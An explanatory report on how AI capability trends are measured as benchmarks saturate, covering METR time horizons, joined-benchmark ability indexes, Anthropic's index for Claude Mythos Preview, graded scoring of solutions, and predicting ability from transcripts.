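METR publishes a time horizon only once it has an estimate it is confident in, and after the May 2026 update its chart had none for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Limited staff time is one reason for such gaps. But if METR is also more likely to omit models that are too capable to measure, a trend fitted to the published values will be too flat, just as removing people with perfect scores biases a study of learning.

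### What remains of the trend

The long-run growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, yet doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. Kwa similarly argues that whether the horizon of GPT-2, the earliest model, was half a second or three seconds makes little difference to a trend that covers several orders of magnitude.

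However, the doubling time depends heavily on the starting year. In January 2026, METR compared three periods:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, current suite | Growth per year, current suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

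(The figure for 2019 in the third column uses the old suite's values for models from before 2023.) If growth had been exponential at a steady rate, all three periods would have given roughly the same doubling time. The shorter times for later periods suggest that growth sped up, which agrees with Epoch AI's two-line fit. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth rose from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a large share of computing budgets.

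The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found does not explain the apparent acceleration. When they plotted ability instead of human time, they got nearly the same pattern as METR's horizons, so the growth in ability must have sped up in much the same way, at least on the scale that the logistic curve defines.

The choice of tasks explains part of the acceleration. Switching to the new suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and so measure a slightly different trend.

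Errors in the longest tasks are a more serious concern, since they affect recent models much more than early ones. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that, because most long tasks have no measured human times, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. The size of the problem depends on the period. Suppose that the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is half of what METR measured, and consider only the first and last points of each period:

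- Since 2019, horizons have doubled about 12 times instead of 13, so the doubling time rises from 196 days to about 212.
- Since the start of 2024, they have doubled about seven times instead of eight, so it rises from 89 days to about 102.
- Over the final year alone, they have doubled about three times instead of four, so it rises from 89 days to about 117.

The same mistake lengthens the estimated doubling time by 8% over the whole period but by about 32% over the last year, which matters most for judging whether growth is speeding up.

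The direction of the error is also uncertain. If METR overestimated how long the long tasks take people, recent growth was slower than it looks. ErnestScribbler suggests that the bias could run the other way, because METR may have assigned its more skilled people to the harder tasks. They would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who did the easier ones would have, so the long tasks would look too short and the growth in horizons too slow. He could not test this with the published data.

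Testing newer models on the same suite cannot show which rate is right. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours. Opus 4.6 appeared about ten weeks later, and its horizon should have been about 6 hours if horizons double every 196 days, or about 8 hours if they double every 89. The measured interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, includes both. A year after Opus 4.5, the three rates in the table would put the leading horizon at about 18, 34 or 85 hours. The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest, but all three are above 16 hours, the range METR calls unreliable.

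### Evidence from unsaturated data

Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks are still far from their ceiling. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%.

METR's formulas can be used to estimate rough horizons from these figures. If each group of tasks is placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its range, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the fitted slope fell from 1.0 to about 0.7. So the same data can show rapid growth at 50% success and very little at 80%, the level on which Naam based his claim that real-world progress lags behind the forecasts.

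These horizons are rough estimates. They rest on two groups of tasks, OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates itself, and the 80% horizons are extrapolated to lengths far shorter than any task in either group. The increase in success on tasks of a few hours doesn't depend on that extrapolation. Over seven months, it was 1.0 logits for the shorter tasks and 1.3 for the longer ones.

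METR has also extended its own measurements. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on models' ability to do AI research. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The news report describes the lengths of these tasks as estimates. If METR has few measured human times for them, the uncertainty that Cunningham pointed out will affect the new part of the trend too.

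## Does joining many benchmarks keep the trend measurable?

METR's time horizon relies on one set of tasks, so METR has to write longer tasks whenever models can complete nearly all of the existing ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines existing benchmarks. These differ in difficulty, so some are still informative when others have saturated. But comparing a score of 60% on a hard benchmark with 95% on an easy one requires putting both on the same scale.

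### How two benchmarks come to share a scale

The logistic curve that Ho and colleagues fit has one ability per model for all benchmarks, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (ability − D)))

The fit uses no information about release dates or computing power, so any trend in the estimated abilities comes from the scores.

Suppose the eight models of the running example also take a second benchmark, with 200 tasks of difficulty +5:

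| Model | Ability | First benchmark (difficulty 0) | Second benchmark (difficulty +5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | 73.1% | 1.8% |
| 5 | +2 | 88.1% | 4.7% |
| 6 | +3 | 95.3% | 11.9% |
| 7 | +4 | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| 8 | +5 | 99.3% | 50.0% |

The second benchmark easily separates the three scenarios that looked the same on the first. The eighth model scores 50.0% if ability grew steadily, 26.9% if it stopped rising at +4, and 88.1% if it jumped to +7, with a standard error of two to four percentage points.

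This shows how far apart the seventh and eighth models are. Only the first benchmark measures the first four models well, so an analyst who wants to know whether growth has changed since then also has to know how the two benchmarks relate. The scores of models that took both show this. The fifth model scored 88.1% on the first benchmark, which puts it two logits above that benchmark's difficulty, and 4.7% on the second, which puts it three logits below that one's. If the slopes are equal, the second benchmark is five logits harder.

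If the second benchmark's slope is unknown, one shared model is not enough to estimate it, because many combinations of slope and difficulty would fit that model's score. Two shared models of different ability are enough in principle to estimate both slope and difficulty, but the estimates are imprecise. If only models 5 and 6 took both benchmarks, the second benchmark's slope relative to the first's would have a standard error of about 56%. If models 4 to 7 took both, the standard error would be about 24%.

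An error in the second benchmark's difficulty shifts all the later ability estimates equally, so their growth rate doesn't change. An error in its slope multiplies the later growth rate, which can make steady growth look like an acceleration.

No single model can link the oldest AI benchmarks to the newest. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, while o1 and o3 would probably both do almost perfectly on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Comparing early models with recent ones therefore requires a chain of models and benchmarks in between, and each link adds error. After four links with independent slope errors of 24%, the size of a unit at the far end of the chain would be uncertain by roughly half.

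Their data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to connect the rest of the data. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, the first GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Using a different benchmark as the reference changed the estimates only slightly.

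### Separating models, benchmarks and harnesses

An agent's score also depends on its harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out which comparisons a leaderboard needs in order to separate the effects of models, benchmarks and harnesses:

| To separate | The data must include |
|---|---|
| A model's general ability from its skill at one benchmark | The same models on several benchmarks |
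| A harness's general effect from its effect on one benchmark | The same harnesses on several benchmarks |
| How well a model suits a harness in general from how well it does so on one benchmark | The same pairs of model and harness on several benchmarks |
| Lasting differences between models from their luck with particular tasks | Several models and harnesses on each task |

Shared models must also connect all the benchmarks into one network, and so must shared harnesses. Suppose two groups of benchmarks have no model or harness in common. Adding one logit to every ability and every difficulty in the second group would leave all the predictions unchanged, so we couldn't tell from the data which group has the better models. A Bayesian fit would still return an ability for every model, but the estimated difference between the groups would come from the prior.

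The leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analysed covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 harnesses, with most combinations missing. It still meets the conditions because nine models appear on every benchmark, one harness appears on eight of the nine, and a second harness connects the ninth to the rest. The main sources of variation are therefore identifiable, but the estimates may not be precise. The data provide little information about the general effect of a harness that appears on only one benchmark.

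They also calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone, because a different harness could change their order. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability for models by at most 0.10, since each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75.

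These results support joining benchmarks to rank models from the same period. Measuring a trend also requires results that overlap across time, with old and new models run in the same harness. Ho and colleagues' data only partly meet this requirement. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself with a consistent setup, but the outside results generally come from different harnesses. Ho and colleagues' equation has no term for the harness, so if harnesses improved over the years, that improvement is counted as growth in the models' ability.

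### The trend and the break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues estimate that the ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about half the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. When they repeated the analysis 100 times with randomly chosen subsets of the benchmarks, 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also checked whether developers had inflated the trend by training for well-known benchmarks. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on ones they don't. The difference equals less than three months of progress and was not statistically significant, so the average rate looks fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks.

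Evidence for a change in the rate is weaker. When a line with one bend is fitted to the record, the best fit puts the bend in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the factor of two that Ho and colleagues had set as the threshold for reporting an acceleration. The bend also comes about five months before o1-preview, although they think reasoning models probably explain why growth after September 2024 exceeded the earlier trend. The date of any bend is uncertain because so few models set records.

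The method was tested on artificial data to see how quickly it could detect an acceleration. In a typical run, 600 models and 30 steadily harder benchmarks were introduced over ten years. The models' ability rose at a constant rate until 2027, then at least twice as fast. Each model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. From these scores, the method had to estimate every model's ability, find when the growth rate changed, and compare the rates before and after.

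With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on the delay. Raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. The delay differed surprisingly little between a doubling of the rate and an eightfold rise.

However, the method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the runs in which none had occurred, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If we start with a 20% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and assume the method detects every real doubling, a detection raises that probability to only about 40% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38)). Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

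The simulation is also easier than the real task because it uses only scores between 5% and 95%, which excludes results near the ceiling and the floor. It shows how well the method works with informative benchmarks, but gives little evidence of how well it works when none remain for the best models.

### When nearly every benchmark is too easy

Joining benchmarks adds their information together, but saturated benchmarks contribute very little. Suppose a model has an ability of +10 and takes six benchmarks of 200 tasks each, with difficulties from 0 to +5. It would fail about two of the 1,200 tasks on average. All 1,200 tasks together provide as much information about its ability as eight tasks of difficulty +10 would. If the model fails none, which has a probability of about 12%, the six benchmarks give only a lower limit on its ability, as a single benchmark with no failures would.

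The fitting software still returns a finite ability estimate. Ho and colleagues penalise extreme values of the abilities, difficulties and slopes, which keeps the fit stable. The estimate for a model with nearly perfect scores on every benchmark then depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest hard benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most scores are near the floor. The first model to score well on such a benchmark could then get too high an ability estimate, and the trend would appear to bend upward until models of intermediate ability had also taken the benchmark.

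How much a nearly perfect score influences the result also depends on what the analyst assumes about errors. Ho and colleagues minimise the squared error in percentage points, so a score of 99% carries about 1/640 as much information about ability as a score of 50%. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) builds a similar scale from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks to study how the price of AI changes at constant quality. Zhu converts the scores to logits and assumes the same error for all of them, so 99% counts as much as 50%.

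On Zhu's scale, the most able models had the most precise ability estimates. The median standard error was 0.187 in the lowest fifth of models by ability and 0.084 in the highest fifth, because developers and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. Broader testing does improve precision, but the calculation assumes that no precision is lost near the ceiling, so it could not have detected such a loss.

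### Uneven errors and unreliable distances

A trend line through estimated abilities usually treats every point as equally reliable. Among the 782 models on Zhu's scale, the standard errors run from 0.033 to 3.337. Zhu compared three ways of dealing with this: using each estimate as if it were exact, drawing many plausible abilities for each model and combining the results, and regression calibration. The last method moves each estimate toward the average of models that entered the market in the same month, keeping this share of its distance from the average:

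share kept = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the model's estimate, and τ² is the variance of true ability around the average. With Zhu's value of 0.275 for τ², an estimate with a standard error of 0.135 keeps 94% of its distance from the average, while one with a standard error of 1.0 keeps 22%.

The choice matters a great deal for a new model that seems far above the trend, because calibration would pull its estimate toward the average and could hide a real leap. Using the raw estimate risks treating an error as a leap. That risk is higher for a line through record-setting models, because overestimated models are more likely to set records. In Zhu's study, the logarithm of the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51 a year with plausible values, 0.75 with calibration and 0.89 with raw estimates. Zhu doesn't claim to know which treatment is correct.

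The benchmarks that link old and new models can have an even larger effect. Zhu used ten, each with at least ten scores on each side of July 2024 and enough remaining spread among the newer models. On six of the nine Zhu could test, models from different release years performed differently than their overall ability predicted. This could be because some models had seen the questions in training, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

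Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998). The average ability gain of the models on sale was also nearly the same, at 1.55 standard deviations instead of 1.48. But the distances between individual models changed enough to halve the estimated effect of ability on price. With raw estimates, the yearly fall in the logarithm of the price shrank from 0.89 to 0.38. Zhu concludes that two scales can give the same ranking of models but different distances between them. A claim of acceleration depends on those distances, so it needs more support than an agreed ranking.

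### Anthropic's index and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic used this method to help judge whether a new model had crossed a risk threshold. Its safety policy sets this threshold at AI that could replace its research staff, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Recent models passed nearly all of the company's older tests of research skills, so those tests no longer helped, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

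The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks link the internal and external scores, so the index's values can't be compared with the public ECI. According to the card, most of the benchmarks are below Mythos's level in difficulty, which makes Mythos's score more uncertain.

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and kept only the models that had set a new record. It then split the series at one of the three models before Mythos, fitted a straight line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the split.

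The lower value comes from splitting the series at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. The higher value comes from splitting it at Opus 4.6, where growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. Only one model follows Opus 4.6 in the series, and Anthropic announced it about two months later. If Anthropic had announced it a month later than it did, the 67.4 figure would have been about a third lower.

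The eight-model example shows why the location of the split matters. Suppose that the eighth model leaps to +7, or alternatively that growth doubles after the fifth model and stays at the new rate. Fitting separate lines to the two parts gives these slope ratios:

| Model at which the series is split | One leap at model 8 | Growth doubled after model 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
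| 7 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Moving the split later raises the ratio if the bend came from a single leap, because fewer ordinary steps are averaged in with it, and lowers the ratio if a lasting change began earlier. Anthropic's ratio was much higher with the later split, which suggests that most of the bend came from Mythos. Mythos could be a one-off jump or the first step of a faster trend, and a single model is not enough evidence to tell which.

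### How stable is the bend?

Anthropic found that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then (a walk-forward analysis), to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it first appeared. This check is useful because hard benchmarks and additional scores often arrive after a model's release, but Anthropic gives no figures for this analysis.

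To get error bars, it refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos are wide, and they probably still understate the uncertainty, because any two subsets share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread between random 80% subsets is only half the standard error for a fresh set of benchmarks. The full collection also has few benchmarks at Mythos's level, so refitting on subsets of it can't show how harder tests would have changed the estimate.

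Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the things Mythos does especially well. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is a selection too. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence, although the models' answers are the same. Anthropic also says the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and the method.

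According to its system card, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, was about 1.0 point above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. Mythos was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence against a faster trend, since Mythos had little time to contribute to its development. The slope ratio leaves Opus 4.7 out because it scored below Mythos and so didn't set a record. This is a flaw in the ratio, since a model that falls back to the old trend can't lower it.

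METR later estimated a speed-up of 1.9 on the same index. This favours the lower end of Anthropic's range, since it is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic got with the earlier split.

### From a bend to its cause

An index of ability would show the same acceleration whether it came from human ideas, more computing power or AI systems doing research. Anthropic's threshold concerns only acceleration caused by AI, so checking whether AI was the cause requires other evidence. Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

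The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. Anthropic concluded that these people had made the advances without significant help from AI. If this is right, it explains the bend. But Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish and shared more of them only with external reviewers, so other outsiders can't check the claim.

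Anthropic also points out that if AI did speed up the work on Mythos, the models responsible were its predecessors, and any contribution from Mythos would appear only in later models. This is a good reason not to treat the bend in the slope as a measurement of what Mythos can do for research, but it doesn't show that Mythos falls short of the threshold.

The third reason concerns productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of a wide range of answers). Anthropic argues that this less than doubles the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It argues that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

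This argument depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Suppose progress is proportional to output raised to a power e. If 40 times the output doubles progress, e is about 0.19, and the fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. If e is 0.5, the same gain doubles progress. Whether the survey result is reassuring therefore depends on modest differences in e, and the staff's estimates of their own productivity are also uncertain.

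Anthropic followed up on early reports that Mythos had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. Anthropic notes that it investigated only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

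Anthropic concluded that Mythos did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied most on its experience of using the model in daily work, where Mythos did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. It gave the index less weight and uses it mainly to rule out AI-driven acceleration, because if overall progress has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up.

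A steady rise in the index is weaker evidence than it seems that AI isn't speeding up AI progress. It is doubtful that the index would show an acceleration when most of its benchmarks are too easy for the newest model. Something else could also be slowing progress down. If growth in computing power slowed while AI took over more of the research, the two effects could cancel out, and the index would keep rising at its old rate.

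## Can more be learned from tasks that every leading model solves?

Combining benchmarks keeps a trend measurable only while some of them still separate the best models. But even a benchmark that every leading model passes may hold unused information, because a pass-or-fail score discards most of what happened during the test. If the task is to speed up a slow database query, a solution that barely meets the time limit gets the same score as one that runs ten times faster. Saturation is therefore partly a result of the scoring, and researchers have tried to recover the lost information by grading the quality of solutions and examining how the models reached them.

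### Two problems with pass-or-fail scores

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks. To measure how finely each scoring rule ranks the top ten AI systems, they went down the ranking and started a new tier whenever a system was significantly worse than the best one in the current tier.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that pass-or-fail verdicts are too coarse to separate similar systems. In September 2024, the top ten systems' scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Two years later, the top ten spanned 3.6 points and formed one tier. These ten systems all solve the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all fail another 51, which leaves 164 tasks to tell them apart.

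Errors in the tests are larger than the score gaps between neighbouring systems. OpenAI's audits had shown that tests can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write tests for code that the original tests had missed. It also generated plausible but wrong solutions and added tests to catch them. The top 30 systems had produced 11,041 solutions that passed the original tests, and the stricter tests rejected 19.78% of these. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

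Dong and colleagues used these results to check whether better tests would restore the ranking. The correction reversed the order of 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was already mostly noise. However, the correction narrowed the top tier from 23 systems to five. It also made the tasks more informative, since p(1−p), where p is the pass rate, is about 40% larger at 62.2% than at 78.8%.

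Pass-or-fail scoring also gives no credit for beating the standard. *ALE-Bench* (2025) consists of past programming contests on problems, such as routing and scheduling, that have no known optimum. The top ten of 145 models form three tiers by contest score. When Dong and colleagues instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, all ten fell into one tier, and five models passed 39 of the 40 problems. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, but a pass doesn't record by how much. Adding partial credit for runs below the median still gave one tier, while adding credit for how far runs exceeded it restored all three.

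### A score with room above the reference

Dong and colleagues propose to grade each valid solution by

score = ln(J / J_base) / ln(J_ref / J_base)

where J is the measured quantity, such as speed, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a strong reference solution. Scores below 0 count as 0 and scores above 3 count as 3. Suppose an expert made a program twice as fast. A model that also doubles the speed scores 1, one that makes the program four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it eight times as fast, or faster still, scores 3.

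The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit of measurement, so it must be a function f of only the ratio x = J/J_base. The credit for doubling the speed plus the credit for then tripling it should also equal the credit for a sixfold speed-up. In general, f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Dividing by ln(J_ref/J_base) gives the reference a score of 1.

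The limit of 3 is a convention that keeps any single task from dominating the average. Without it, a task that the expert had sped up by only 0.1% would have accounted for a third of the total score on one benchmark. A few tasks can also dominate a linear score. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the linear total, compared with 11% of the logarithmic total.

The second requirement matters most for estimating a trend, because it sets the unit of measurement by assumption, as the logistic curve does in item response theory. Going from twice to four times the original speed may take much more ability than the first doubling did. Graded scores may also have a ceiling, since there may be a best possible solution even if nobody knows it, and progress will appear to slow as models approach it.

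### Why a higher pass mark only moves the problem

The usual response to a saturated test is a harder one. ALE-Bench keeps the contest score of every run, so Dong and colleagues could simulate this by raising the pass mark on the same tasks. They compared 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 released later:

| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier top ten | Tiers, later top ten | Earlier models scoring zero on every task |
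|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass mark at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Logarithmic score, limited to 3 | 2 | 3 | 0% |

A single pass mark separates models only within a limited range of ability. In the eight-model example, tasks of difficulty 0 give at least half their maximum information about abilities between −1.8 and +1.8, a range that covers less than two years of growth. Raising the pass mark until the difficulty is +5 shifts the range to 3.2–6.8 without widening it. Setting several pass marks per task covers several ranges, and a continuous score works like a pass mark at every possible score.

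The simulation leaves out the new tasks that a real new version would add. Dong and colleagues also had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 of the later models. When they used only the other 32, the later top ten still formed three tiers under the graded score and one tier under the median-human mark.

Recording the measured quantity also helps preserve a trend, because anyone can then re-score old runs even after developers withdraw the models. Published results are much harder to compare. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports on flagship models from seven developers and found that only a third of the results on agent benchmarks could be compared with those for the same developer's previous flagship.

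### Where graded credit did not help

Credit above the reference helped mainly where the pass-or-fail score had stopped separating the best models:

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass or fail | Tiers, partial credit up to the reference | Tiers, credit above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
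| SWE-fficiency (faster software projects) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (data-science competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On MLE-bench, a few extreme results made the graded scores noisier than the pass/fail verdicts. SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous, but it puts all seven models in one tier because failed tasks dominate the average. Graded scoring could add little on METR's tasks, because only 3.7% of runs beat the reference.

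Many tasks have no quantity to grade. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, only 18 of the 89 tasks have tests that compare a measured quantity with a threshold. A sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified contained none. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 of those 18 tasks with four models, three of which tied on passes. On one task, all runs of these three models passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. But over all 13 tasks, the quantities separated only one more pair of models than the pass/fail results did, and that difference was no longer significant among passing runs alone.

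Partial credit can reveal more when models rarely solve a task completely. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 100 programming tasks a list of weighted criteria. Four of the seven models tested fully solved the task in only 1.0–3.8% of runs, but their average partial credit ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly ahead of the other three. However, the task's author chooses the weights, and a model can earn credit for the easy parts without getting closer to a full solution.

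### Predicting ability from correct answers

Tasks without a measurable quantity still produce a transcript, the full record of how a model reached its answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts of correct answers to easy tasks predict results on harder ones.

The study simulates saturation with past results in science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, a task counts as saturated if the three strongest models of the previous half-year all solved it. The prediction methods use only correct transcripts from up to 100 such tasks per field. An IRT fit to the remaining, harder tasks then gives the ability that they should have predicted. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the errors were:

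| Prediction based on | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Average ability of the previous half-year's models | 1.37 |
| A language model's rating of each transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Embeddings (numerical representations of the text) | 1.01 |
| Thirteen countable features | 0.86 |
| A language model's comparisons of two transcripts | 0.26 |

The countable features include transcript and reasoning length, the number of tool calls, and how often the model hedges, corrects itself or checks its work. In the study's main test, which also penalises unstable predictions, only the comparisons clearly beat the first row.

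In each comparison, a language model acting as judge reads two correct transcripts for the same task and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. Comparisons between older models of known ability show how strongly its choices respond to ability:

log-odds of being preferred = k × difference in ability

Once k is known, the formula gives a new model's ability. If k is 0.5 and the judge prefers the new model to an older one 62% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.5, so the new model is about one unit more able.

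The comparisons cut the baseline's squared error by a factor of 5.3, but the baseline assumes that new models are on average no better than the last ones. In coding, the average ability of the study's models rose by 1.2 units from early to late 2025 and by 1.0 in the following half-year. Judging by the study's overall ability estimates, a forecaster who assumed that the previous gain would repeat would have cut the baseline's error in early 2026 by about 87% in coding and 85% in cybersecurity. The comparisons cut it by 93% in coding and 88% in cybersecurity. Transcripts may therefore add only a little to a trend line while the trend is steady, and be useful mainly for showing when it changes.

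### When the predictions fail

The method missed most of a large gain in capability in early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. In maths, the squared error was 0.24 for the three new models that did not reason at length and 6.20 for the five that did. The predictions for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge only about halved the error. Predictions from the countable features were even worse, with a mean squared error of 578 in maths, probably because the new transcripts were unlike anything in the calibration data.

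Predictions also get worse when the models used for calibration are too old. For science models from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with calibration models from late 2025, 0.47 with models from early 2025 and 10.39 with models from 2023. Predictions were equally poor for models older than the calibration set. Greater ability alone did not increase the error of the comparisons.

The method is least accurate when every model solves the task. If a task counts as saturated only when every old and new model in the period solved it, the comparisons' error across all four fields rises from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error. In coding it rises from 7% to 19%, but in science from 33% to 118%, which is worse than the baseline. Science transcripts are often short, while two successful programming attempts can look very different.

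More transcripts don't reliably help, because the judge can make the same mistake every time. In a worked example from the study, the judge preferred the answer with a longer derivation and missed an error in that derivation.

### Could a change in style look like a trend?

A method can measure a trend only if the relation between ability and the observed data stays the same from one generation of models to the next. Suppose ability in the eight-model example stops rising at +4, but the developer trains the eighth model to explain its steps more fully. If k is 0.5 and the judge prefers the eighth model's transcripts to those of the seventh 62% of the time, that model will seem to have gained one logit, as it would under steady growth.

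Formatting could have an even larger effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that four of five language models preferred markdown-formatted answers to plain prose in 73–97% of cases, while two human annotators preferred them in 57% of cases in a small sample. With k at 0.5, a 73% preference would look like a gain of two logits, or a year of growth in the example.

Response length and cost are also unreliable measures of ability. *OckBench* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that reasoning models' outputs grow about fivefold a year, but the training method in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shortened responses by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2 with almost no loss of accuracy. In *GardenBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K2 were similarly accurate, but one wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens (word fragments) on average and the other more than 3,000. Dong and colleagues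 therefore report cost separately from quality. When they combined the two on ALE-Bench, the combined measure mostly ranked models by cost.

Graded quality can also improve without a general gain in ability. If developers start rewarding fast code in training, speed-ups will grow even if the models can't solve any harder problems. The models will have improved at writing fast code, but that is weak evidence of progress in general ability.

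Anchors can reveal changes in how a benchmark measures models. Dong and colleagues keep the baseline and reference solutions fixed and time them again on the machine that runs the new models, so that faster hardware does not count as progress. They also split ALE-Bench into an easier and a harder half to imitate two versions of a test. Re-running three reference systems on both halves linked the scores to within 1–3 points, almost as accurately as re-running every old model. Such anchors need a fixed harness, since Liu and colleagues found that the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 29.8 points between harnesses.

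Judges also need fixed reference points. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) warns that providers sometimes update the models they host without notice. Researchers can guard against this by using a saved copy of an open model as the judge, or by having the current judge repeat old comparisons.

But anchors are old models and old solutions, so they can't show whether ability and style are related differently in new models. Testing this requires harder tasks that the new models sometimes fail. With 25 independent tasks that a model solves about half the time, the standard error of its estimated ability is 0.4 logits, small enough to detect an error as large as the one for the first reasoning models. Researchers would have to repeat this check for each generation, because the error can change quickly. In maths, the comparisons had an error of 0.11 in late 2024, far below the baseline's 0.53,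 but half a year later their error was 3.97, against the baseline's 3.41.

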